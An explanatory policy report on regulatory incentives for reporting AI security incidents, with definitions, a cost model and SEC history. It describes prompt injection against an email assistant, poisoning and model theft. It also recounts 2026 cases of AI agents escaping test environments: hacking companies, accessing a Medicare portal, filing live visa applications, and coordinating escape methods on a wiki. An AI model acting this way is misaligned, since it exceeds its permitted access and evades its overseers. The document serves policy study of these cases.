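# How regulators can strengthen incentives to report AI security incidents

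## AI security incidents, and who can report them to whom

AI security incident reporting is the practice of telling others that someone has attacked an AI system, or that an AI system has itself broken through security limits. Reports may go to a company that can repair the flaw, to a public authority, or to the public. Aviation, nuclear power and ordinary cybersecurity have had reporting systems for decades, because the organization hit first knows things that could protect the next one. Companies that develop or use AI hold most of this knowledge about their own systems, but they often gain little by sharing it. Regulators can encourage reporting by recommending it, requiring it, protecting the information companies submit, or treating those that come forward more leniently.

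In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many of the companies' own researchers thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had happened over those months. Such a wide range raises questions about how well anyone was monitoring the models. In October, three US agencies responded with voluntary guidance. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defense agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains the most careful official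 definitions so far of what can go wrong when an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own, using software tools) breaks its limits. It refers to advanced AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence", the US government's current term.

### From weakness to incident

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) applies existing computer security terms to AI. A weakness is a type of fault. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that someone could exploit, and an attack is the act of exploiting it. An incident is an event that breaches a system's security or threatens to. It may expose secrets, corrupt the system or its data, or stop the system from working.

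Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox and client files. The weakness is that language models in general do not reliably distinguish instructions from text they are only supposed to read. The vulnerability is that this firm's assistant reads mail from strangers and can send files without anyone's approval. The attack is an email to the assistant containing a hidden order to forward last year's tax returns, a technique called prompt injection. If the assistant sends the returns, the firm has had an incident. If it drafts the message but an employee happens to notice and deletes the draft, the firm has had a near miss.

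A vulnerability in an AI system can lie in the model, the training data, the instructions the system runs on, or the ordinary software around it. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a flaw, catalogued in 2023, in TensorFlow, a software library developers use to build models.

Definitions of "incident" differ on whether they include near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA treat a near miss as something that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for events that either caused harm or could have. A rule requiring companies to report "incidents" would therefore cover the deleted email under the second definition but not the first. Anyone drafting such a rule has to choose between them, and also decide how to treat failures that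 appear only in deliberate testing, which Bieringer and colleagues count as part of AI security.

### The AI system as target and as source

In a conventional attack, the AI system is the target. Bieringer and colleagues describe three basic forms: evasion, poisoning and model theft. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input so that the model gets it wrong, as when the author of a malicious program changes it until an AI-based malware detector lets it through. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or its labels so that the model learns badly. Model theft can be an ordinary computer break-in in which the thief copies the model file. A thief who can't get the file can instead send the model many queries and train an imitation on the answers.

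NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It need not affect anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The accounting firm's assistant therefore did not cause a control incident, because the attacker's hidden message instructed it. The agencies treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. If the assistant had mailed out the same tax returns without being instructed to, while pursuing a task it had been given, that could have been a control incident. The classification depends on the cause, which the company may not yet know when it first reports the incident.

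The two categories also overlap. When an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's servers, the developer has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorization, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorized payments. A reporting rule written for cyberattacks, which requires companies to identify whose data or computers an intruder compromised, could miss these incidents.

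Criminals can also use AI as a tool. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists AI systems that deceive people on an attacker's behalf, for instance by writing better phishing emails. This is misuse of a working system, not an attack on the AI or a control incident. Not all official sources make this distinction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, groups misuse and malfunction with attacks on AI systems as "SI incidents".

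### Four kinds of reporter, three audiences

The developer, the company that trained the model, has the training records and the logs of its own tests. A deployer is a company that uses the model in its own product or work, like the accounting firm. It sees what the system does with real customers and files. Outside researchers look for flaws in systems they do not work on, so they may know of a vulnerability before it has harmed anyone. An affected third party may find an intruder in its network without knowing that the intruder is somebody's AI agent. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies that train or test agents to open a channel for receiving reports from such parties.

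Experience in other industries suggests that regulators should collect reports from more than just developers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Knowledge about AI failures is probably at least as scattered, because one model can be used in thousands of products. NIST says it has yet to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

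AI security incidents can be reported to the vendor (whoever makes the flawed product and can repair it), a public authority, or the public. The October guidance has a slightly different list because it is written for companies whose own agents have misbehaved. It recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. These channels serve different purposes. In NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), information sharing means a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for collective learning, while incident reporting means a formal notification to a designated government body.

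One event can call for several of these messages, each with different contents. For example, a developer's agent might escape from a test by exploiting a flaw in another firm's networking software, and then break into a hosting company.

| Who hears from the developer | What they need | What can wait or stay out |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | Times, accounts and machines involved, so that it can shut the entry and look for anything the agent left behind | The developer's theory of why the agent did it |
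| The maker of the networking software | A technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw | The name of the hosting company |
| The authority | Who has suffered harm, how badly, whether the agent is still active, whether other developers run the same risk | The complete technical analysis |
| The public | What happened, whom it affected, what the developer has changed | Working details of a flaw that nobody has repaired yet |

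If all four received the same form, either the public would learn too much or the software maker would learn too little. For reports to the authority, Wei and Heim also distinguish reporting for learning from reporting for accountability. They find that systems which try to do both are rare, because the prospect of a fine deters the people the authority wants to learn from.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

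Flaws in conventional software are routinely handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after an agreed time for repair. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the purpose as reducing the adversary's advantage while a repair is under way. The finder waits because announcing a flaw that has no fix helps attackers, but eventually publishes because users remain exposed if the flaw stays hidden.

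The process begins when a finder discovers a flaw and someone, usually the finder, reports it to the vendor. The vendor verifies the report and ranks its urgency against others in the queue. It then develops and tests a repair, normally a software patch, which the reporter may try out. During this time, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an embargo. Many researchers allow 90 days, a norm that Google's Project Zero research team popularized, according to the security company Cogent. After that they may publish even if no patch exists, which puts pressure on the vendor. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a reason to move faster. The process ends with a public advisory and the patch, which deployers have to install to close the flaw on their machines.

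If the vendor does not answer, or if the flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator can step in. CISA does this in the United States, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists AI among the technologies it covers. With the NSA and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, CISA published a guide in July 2026 for companies that want to set up their own disclosure programs, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

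The process ends with a public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which has numbered publicly disclosed flaws since 1999 so that everyone can refer to the same one. Many of the organizations that assign the numbers are software vendors covering their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the numbering organization closest to the product the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that organization declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, has another organization assign the number. If a vendor has no numbering role and refuses to request a number, MITRE, the assigner of last resort, accepts a valid request directly from the finder. A numbering organization that publicizes a flaw under a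 number it assigned must publish the full record within 72 hours, naming at least one product that is or may be affected and the type or cause of the flaw.

So a vendor cannot keep a flaw out of the list merely by ignoring it. The list's rules forbid refusing a flaw a number solely because the technology is AI, but they advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would normally exclude an unreleased model or a company's internal test environment. The list also records vulnerabilities, not incidents, so a reader cannot learn from it whom an attacker hit or that an agent escaped. The routine also assumes that the vendor can produce a patch, which Bieringer and colleagues doubt for many AI flaws.

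The CVE list is under some strain. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) describes an effort to raise the quality of the records as their number surges. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to write CISA's role into law after a contracting failure in 2025.

### What legal force each instrument has

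All of these disclosure systems are voluntary. Even the mandatory CVE rules bind only organizations that have joined the program, and the strongest sanction is to end an organization's numbering role. A regulator that wants more reports has stronger instruments, which differ in the consequences for a company that ignores them. Agencies also do much of their work between Wei and Heim's categories of voluntary and mandatory reporting, through guidance that creates no new duty but still changes what a careful company does.

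The mildest kind is a recommendation, such as the October 2026 document, which advises developers to notify the government. A developer does not break the law by disregarding it. Recommendations can still have legal effect indirectly, if a government buyer writes them into a contract or a plaintiff cites them in court as evidence of what counts as reasonable care.

An agency can issue interpretive guidance to explain what it thinks an existing law requires of companies. The law itself, rather than the guidance, creates the duty. US agencies can issue such guidance without the public consultation that a binding rule usually needs. However, courts need not agree with the agency's reading, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges have had to reach their own view of what a statute means. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US stock markets,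 issued guidance in 2018 on how existing disclosure law applied to cyberattacks on listed companies, and adopted a binding regulation on the subject in 2023.

An enforcement policy sets out when an agency will pursue a violation and when it will not. In 2022, for example, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. Such a policy can work as a safe harbor, a promise that people who meet stated conditions will not face punishment, but the protection is limited. The agency can withdraw the policy, a defendant generally cannot enforce it in court, and it does not stop a private company or another authority from suing.

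In the United States, a regulation is a legally binding rule that an agency issues. The agency can issue one only if the legislature has given it the power to do so, and usually does so after publishing a draft and considering comments. A court can strike down the regulation if the agency has exceeded that power. While a regulation that requires reporting is in force, a company that fails to comply is breaking the law and risks whatever penalty the statute provides. The European Union uses the word differently. The Parliament and the Council enacted its AI Act, which is called a "regulation" but is closer to an American statute.

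Statutes rank above regulations and often leave the details to them. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress ordered companies to report major cyberattacks but left CISA to decide by regulation which companies and attacks the duty covers. A legislature can also give those who report incidents protections that an agency usually cannot promise by itself, such as immunity from private lawsuits over a report or an exemption from public-records requests.

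## Why companies keep AI security incidents to themselves

All of these instruments work by changing a calculation that a company makes once it has discovered an incident. Reporting costs the company *c* and brings it a private benefit *b*. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless the incident comes to light anyway. That happens with probability *p*, and it leaves the company worse off by *s* than if the secret had held. The expected loss from silence is therefore *p* × *s*, and a company that looks only to its own interest reports when

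*c* < *b* + *p* × *s*

The cost *c* includes staff time, legal fees, lost customers, lawsuits that draw on the report, and any trade secrets it reveals. The benefit *b* is usually small. An authority may help with the repair, or customers may respect the company's candor. The probability *p* depends on who else has evidence, such as a victim or an unhappy employee. The loss *s* includes the bad publicity and lawsuits that a report would also have brought, plus whatever the concealment adds, such as a fine for breaking a duty to report.

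Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant for customer service discovers that attackers have tricked the assistant into approving false refunds. No personal data leaked, so no data-breach law applies. In this example, with invented numbers, reporting would cost the company $3 million: $0.5 million for staff and lawyers, $1 million in expected settlements with clients, and $1.5 million in lost business. Reporting would also bring $0.4 million in benefits. If the company keeps quiet, it estimates a 10% chance that the incident will be exposed, at a loss of $12 million. Keeping quiet therefore has an expected cost of $0.4 million in forgone benefits + 0.1 × $12 million = $1.6 million, which is $1.4 million less than the cost of reporting.

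Suppose a report would have let other companies with similar assistants avoid $20 million in fraud. That sum is not in the inequality, because the reporting company would receive none of it. This is the main economic argument for regulators to get involved.

A regulator can try to change any of the four terms. In the example, the company would report if the chance of exposure rose above about 22%, or if the loss on exposure rose above $26 million. Smaller changes can also work in combination. A law that kept reports out of civil lawsuits might remove the $1 million in settlements, cutting the cost of reporting to $2 million, which is still more than the $1.6 million on the right-hand side. Inspections that raised the chance of exposure to 15% would increase the right-hand side to $2.2 million, which is still less than the original $3 million cost. With both measures, reporting would be cheaper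 by $0.2 million.

Some penalties discourage reporting. Suppose a regulator imposes a $2 million fine for the poor security that let the attackers in, whether or not the company reports. A company that reports is certain to pay the fine, while one that stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of paying it. The fine therefore raises the cost of reporting from $3 million to $5 million, but raises the expected cost of silence only from $1.6 million to $1.8 million. The advantage of silence grows from $1.4 million to $3.2 million. A fine for concealment would instead raise the expected cost of silence without raising the cost of reporting.

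| Instrument | Term it moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Lowers *c*, may raise *b* | A standard form and a known contact save work, and the authority can send useful warnings back |
| Reporting threshold | Sets where *s* rises | Silence is a violation only for incidents above the threshold |
| Deadlines and penalties | Raise *s* | A company that hides an incident and gets caught pays for the hiding as well |
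| Audits and protection for whistleblowers | Raise *p* | More people can find and expose a hidden incident |
| Protection of reported information | Lowers *c* | Plaintiffs and competitors get less out of the report |
| Leniency for companies that report | Lowers *c*, leaves *s* alone | The lower penalty goes only to companies that come forward |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Raises *p* | More people look for flaws and publish them |

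The inequality is a simplification. Companies can only guess at *p* and *s*, and the manager who decides may care more about keeping their job than about the company's expected losses. Companies also choose when to report. Even a company that intends to report eventually may be tempted to wait a month, because it would learn more about what happened and risk exposure only during that month.

### Evidence from ordinary cybersecurity

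Successful concealment is hard to measure because it leaves no public record. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, partly got around this by using share prices to compare attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month an attack came to light, companies that had disclosed it lost about 0.7% of their market value, while companies that had withheld it lost about 3.6%. For a company worth $10 billion, those losses would be about $70 million and $360 million.

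They read this as a sign that managers disclose the milder attacks and hide the severe ones. From the two price reactions, they also estimated that managers disclose once investors see about a 40% chance that an attack has happened. By then, silence protects the share price much less because investors' suspicion has already begun to lower it.

The price gap has at least two possible causes, though, and share prices alone cannot separate them. The withheld attacks may have been worse, investors may have punished the concealment itself, or both. If the attacks were worse, public records omit many of the incidents that others most need to know about. If investors punished concealment, *s* can be substantial even where no regulator imposes a fine. The 40% figure also depends on a model of how managers and investors reason, because nobody observed what investors believed.

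A more basic limit is that the sample includes only withheld attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so the study cannot measure what share of all attacks companies conceal. The sample also covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes many AI developers.

In January 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of the victims of Hive, a ransomware group (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment), had reported to law enforcement. The FBI could see whom Hive was attacking because it had secret access to the group's network for seven months. The figure covers only one criminal group, and some of the victims who didn't go to law enforcement may have told customers or another agency. Reporting could have helped the victims, because the FBI had keys that could unlock their files, but they had no way of knowing this.

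### What is different about AI

Most of the reasons companies keep quiet about cybersecurity incidents also apply to AI. Bieringer and colleagues argue that existing reporting systems will fail for AI security, and they describe several features of AI that give companies even less incentive to report.

The first problem is that many AI flaws have no patch. For most large models and most attacks, it is hard even to test whether a defense works, and attackers often respond to a new defense by looking for inputs it does not cover. A company that reports such a flaw may be describing an attack that still works on its own product, and a 90-day embargo does not help if the flaw will still be unfixed when it ends. This raises *c*, and it lowers *b* because the recipient of the report has no fix to send back. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in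 batches, which would give vendors time to restrict access to the model or add conventional security around it, even if they could not fix the model.

Models also share weaknesses. Evasion attacks, which work through altered inputs, can affect almost any model. Much of the value of a report therefore goes to competitors, which widens the gap between the company's own benefit and everyone's. Shared weaknesses may also make companies slightly less reluctant to report, since customers have less reason to leave over a weakness that every rival has. Bieringer and colleagues point out that public catalogs already list the general weaknesses. Evidence of which ones attackers actually exploit is still missing, and the companies under attack are the obvious source.

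Tracing the cause of an AI failure can be difficult or impossible. The fault may lie in polluted training data, a model obtained from someone else, or code that altered the model during training. This makes investigation more expensive, which raises *c*, and makes it harder for outsiders to link an incident to a particular company, which lowers *p*. The uncertainty also makes it easier for teams inside a company to pass responsibility to one another. Earlier research found that responsibility for security often ends up with "another team", and Bieringer and colleagues expect AI to make this worse because companies have not decided when the AI team or the security team should step in.

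The number of incidents also discourages reporting. A software bug is usually a single fault that the vendor can fix once, but an attack on a model may work one query at a time, and researchers know dozens or even hundreds of ways to construct some kinds of harmful input. Each disclosure now involves engineers, security staff, lawyers and communications staff. If one disclosure cost a hypothetical $50,000, reporting a thousand minor incidents would cost $50 million, even though hardly any of them would do the company much harm if they became public. Bieringer and colleagues want reports that are quick to write, machine-readable and based on documents companies already have, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits.

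The last obstacle is secrecy. A company can usually share the vulnerable part of an ordinary program, even if it owns the copyright. AI companies often keep their models and data secret, and the most direct way to document an incident would be to disclose both. That raises *c*. Secrecy also lowers *p*, because outsiders cannot easily check what went wrong. Bieringer and colleagues propose demonstrating the mechanism on a public model instead. If a certain string of text makes a company's chatbot repeat private training data, the company could show the same effect on an open model, and other developers could then test their own. This works only if the company has identified the real cause, which it may be unable to do.

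*Mind the Gap* is a position paper that argues mostly from the technical properties of AI, so it is unclear how much weight its arguments deserve. Its claim about frequency is a forecast, and conventional security incidents were still more common in practice when it appeared in 2025. However, its survey of existing databases suggests that few companies were reporting directly. Of nine collections of AI incidents and flaws that it compared in June 2025, five relied on public information such as research papers and press reports. The only one that drew on anonymous reports had 32 entries.

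### How AI vendors treat reports from outside

A company can also avoid learning about flaws in its products by giving outside researchers nowhere to report them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, taken from the market research firm Gartner's lists in nine AI categories. They searched for each company's policy on bug bounty platforms (which run programs that pay for reports of flaws), in the standard contact files on company websites, and on the wider web.

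Researchers found 168 policies, some little more than an email address. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws. The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups.

| Group | Vendors | Share | What researchers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | A policy that covers some AI flaws, or a separate address for them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | A way to report flaws, but no mention of AI in the company's policy |
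| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | No channel at all (96 vendors), or an explicit refusal of AI reports (7) |

The "restrictive" label is a little misleading, since most of these companies had no channel for security reports of any kind, and hardly any had considered AI reports and turned them down. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws may also still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had such a policy but had fixed an AI flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection.

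Companies that train models did better than average. About half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platform vendors. This matters because many AI products run on another company's model, and a researcher who finds a flaw in one may not know which company should fix it, or even whose model it uses.

Policies that did mention AI were selective about what they accepted. Among policies that mentioned each issue, all nine accepted reports of unauthorized access to data, nine of ten accepted model extraction (theft by querying), and ten of fourteen accepted prompt injection. But only three of eleven accepted jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and only one of seven accepted hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. Google said it rejected jailbreaks partly because fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible".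 OpenAI wrote that model security issues are not flaws it can fix directly. Vendors mostly accepted reports of flaws that threatened their own property or resembled an ordinary break-in, and were much less willing to accept reports of flaws they could not repair.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft emphasized model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) in their policies, though these accounted for less than 10% of recorded incidents.

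This mismatch may mean less than it appears to. The database depends heavily on the press, and journalists can't observe the theft of a model the way they can observe a chatbot insulting people, so the database would look much the same if companies concealed most security incidents. A vendor can also reasonably decide that offensive output is a matter for a different team. The policies were also changing quickly. At least twenty companies made AI-related updates in 2024, and the data end in August 2025, so more vendors probably mention AI by now.

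The study covers what vendors accept from others and includes little about what they pass on. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on that.

### Late detection and late disclosure in 2026

The inequality applies only once a company knows about an incident. Until then, it has nothing to conceal, and the remedy is better monitoring. Outsiders can't tell a delay in detection from a delay in reporting unless they know when the company discovered the incident.

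In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticized the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report the incident, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew. A heavier fine for concealment would not have shortened that delay. It could also discourage monitoring if the duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident.

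Hoefer also describes another failure, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to practice on a dummy copy of a US visa application. The dummy would not load, so the model went to the State Department's live site and submitted 20 unfinished applications, some in May and others in August. The department did not process any of them and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic voluntarily told the government about the episode, along with several other things its models had done without instructions. The August filings suggest that Anthropic had either missed the ones in May or failed to fix the cause.

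In Australia, OpenAI was slow both to detect an incident and to disclose it. One of its models was researching public healthcare costs when it entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the government agency concerned, on September 10, 84 days later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox, so the breach went undiscovered for about eight weeks.

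OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. This is a believable reason for delay, since a company that reports early may have to correct itself in public. But the agency needed to examine its own servers, and it could not begin while OpenAI was still investigating. The wait also did not produce an account that both sides agreed on. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and investigators were still examining it in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's personal records.

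Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside lab. According to Fischer and Presta, Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, and then did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. This delay may differ from the delay in telling the victims, who had a more urgent need to know. The outside lab could also have known about the hacks, so the chance of exposure was probably never very low.

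OpenAI's "wiki incident" is the clearest example of late disclosure. OpenAI had given a large group of agents timed web research tasks. The agents should only have been able to read web pages, but they found a way to write to a dormant German wiki, where they shared answers and methods for escaping their test environment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the first successful post to May 24. Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on the wiki on June 21, browsing as a person would, and the agents stopped posting the next day. The public learned of the incident on September 4, when four outside researchers published a reconstruction from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged it a day later.

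The June visits are only circumstantial evidence of what OpenAI knew, but unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). OpenAI replied that claims of its legal team discouraging an investigation were false (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*), which does not quite answer the allegation about executives. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a sharply critical account, identifies two occasions on which OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki: its August 26 technical report on a later incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an August 31 letter to members of Congress who had asked about similar cases.

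OpenAI may not have kept the wiki incident from every regulator. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

OpenAI explained that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", misalignment being model behavior that developers did not intend. The company published such findings in research papers and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The Hugging Face break-in affected the security of two companies, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and, by its own account, disclosed it the next day. Research findings had no deadline and no particular recipient, so filing an event under "research" instead of "security" delayed its disclosure by weeks or months. The wiki episode would probably count as a control incident under the definition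 that US agencies published in October, since the agents got around OpenAI's limits without being instructed to.

The same facts also fit a less charitable explanation, based on the inequality. Hugging Face could be expected to notice a break-in and trace it, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping it secret. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so an incident there was less likely to be noticed. A company that considered only *p* would have disclosed the break-in and kept the wiki incident secret. A company that sincerely regarded the break-in as a security matter and the wiki incident as research would have done the same. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

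If OpenAI did count on secrecy, it misjudged the chance of discovery. Its agents had left thousands of posts on a public website, some under names like "OpenAIResearcher", and deleting the pages did not remove them from the edit history. AI agents make concealment harder in one respect, because those that get onto the internet leave traces on other people's computers, where anyone patient enough may find them. An attack on a company's model may leave traces only in the company's own logs.

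The three cases with usable dates divide quite differently between detection and disclosure:

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip (Anthropic) | About two to three months | A week or two, to the police |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | About eight weeks | About a month, to the Australian government |
| Wiki (OpenAI) | About four weeks, if the June visitors were staff investigating | About eleven weeks, to the public |

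Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the wiki posts, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. The attack ran from July 9 to 13, less than three weeks after the agents stopped posting. Her claim is hard to assess. OpenAI ran both groups of agents, so it would have learned nothing new from disclosing the posts. Disclosure could have helped only by bringing outside pressure or prompting other sites to take precautions. If she is right, some of the harm from OpenAI's silence fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision.

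On September 16, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing such behavior in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It also released six more reports of unexpected or concerning behavior it had observed over the previous six months.

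## How voluntary guidance changes what companies disclose

OpenAI wrote those rules for itself and can change them at any time. A regulator's guidance does not bind companies either, but it comes from outside the company, sometimes from an agency that can enforce a related law. Companies follow some guidance closely and satisfy the rest with a sentence or two of standard text, depending largely on what they risk by ignoring it.

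### How advice works without the force of law

Guidance has the most effect when companies learn from it that an existing duty covers an event they thought was outside the law. Suppose a regulator announced that it read consumer protection law as covering the false refunds in the earlier example. The loss on exposure, *s*, would rise because the company would also risk a penalty for breaking that law, and it could hardly claim later that the law was unclear. In guidance of this kind, the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as "serious incidents" under the AI Act, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding.

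Guidance can also help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. A company cannot always defend itself by showing that the rest of the industry was equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most tug companies did not supply radios. Insurers can ask applicants whether they follow the guidance and charge more if they don't. Hoefer expects incident reports to help insurers learn which controls reduce risk, and to help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. But a lawsuit usually requires that someone was harmed, and many control incidents never harm anyone outside the company.

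Some companies would report if they knew whom to tell. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. A named contact at the agency might have prevented this. Publishing a contact and a standard form costs a regulator little and saves companies legal fees and time.

Finally, guidance can signal a coming rule. A company that expects a binding duty in two years has a reason to start keeping the necessary logs now. NIST said in November that it would update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers. But the signal is weak if companies doubt that a rule will follow.

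In the refund example, reporting cost the company $3 million and silence cost it $1.6 million. Guidance that made reporting easier could remove at most the $0.5 million for staff and lawyers, and the remaining $2.5 million would still exceed the cost of silence. Guidance that pointed to an existing duty would have to add more than $14 million to the loss on exposure, if the chance of exposure stayed at 10%. So guidance alone would not lead this company to report unless the penalty for breaching that duty were very large, but it could lead a company to report if its two costs were already close.

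### The SEC's path from staff advice to a binding rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relied on guidance about cyberattacks for almost twelve years before it adopted a rule. In October 2011, staff in the division that reviews company filings published their view of the existing law. They wrote that no disclosure requirement mentioned cybersecurity, but that several general ones could apply, such as the duty to describe significant risks to the business. They asked companies for specific information instead of generic warnings, and told them to leave out details that would help an attacker. They also warned that if a company had already suffered a serious attack, it would probably not be enough to say that such an attack might happen.

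The guidance had very little legal weight. It stated that it was not a rule and that the Commission had neither approved nor disapproved it. But the staff who wrote it also review companies' annual reports and send letters asking for changes. By the spring of 2013 they had written to about 50 companies about cybersecurity, according to Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair. One was Amazon, whose subsidiary Zappos had lost data on millions of customers to hackers. Amazon objected at first, then added a statement that some subsidiaries had suffered past breaches, without a material effect on its results. An investor would have learned very little from that statement.

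In February 2018, the SEC's five commissioners themselves issued guidance. They told companies to set up procedures so that news of an incident reaches the people who decide on disclosure, and to stop insiders from trading shares before the public knows. They added that an ongoing investigation is not, by itself, a reason to withhold a material incident. Eight years later, OpenAI gave much the same reason for its delay in Australia, but the guidance did not apply to it because it had no listed shares.

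Commissioner Robert Jackson voted for the 2018 guidance reluctantly, because he thought it mostly repeated what the staff had already written. In a speech the next month, he said that in more than 97% of the data breaches companies suffered in 2017, the company did not promptly file a report with the SEC. This figure suggests that the 2011 guidance had not made prompt filing normal. Many of the breaches were probably too small to matter to investors, though, so it does not show that 97% of the companies broke the law.

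A company that ignores this kind of guidance can still be punished, because the law behind it is binding. In 2021, the educational publisher Pearson paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors. Pearson had described a data breach as a hypothetical risk after hackers had stolen student data from the company. SEC staff had warned against this practice ten years earlier.

The SEC adopted its binding rule in July 2023, by three votes to two. Its staff had noticed that the press had reported some incidents that did not appear in company filings. The rule requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The US Attorney General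 can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The four business days start when the company decides that an incident is material. If it discovers an intrusion on Monday, March 1, and decides on Friday, March 12, that it is material, it has to file by Thursday, March 18, 17 days after the discovery. The rule requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay", a standard that is open to dispute.

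Even the SEC's binding rule needed guidance. Early in 2024, several companies, including Microsoft, used the new section of the form for incidents they had not found to be material, so investors could not tell which filings described serious ones. In May 2024, the director of the SEC's filings division asked companies to put immaterial or undecided incidents under a different heading. Many did so, although the request was not binding. Complying took little effort because companies only had to change the heading on news they were already going to publish. In June, the staff explained that companies could privately give business partners more detail than they put in the public filing, provided they followed the usual rules on selective disclosure. The staff added that a company that pays a ransom must still decide whether the attack was material.

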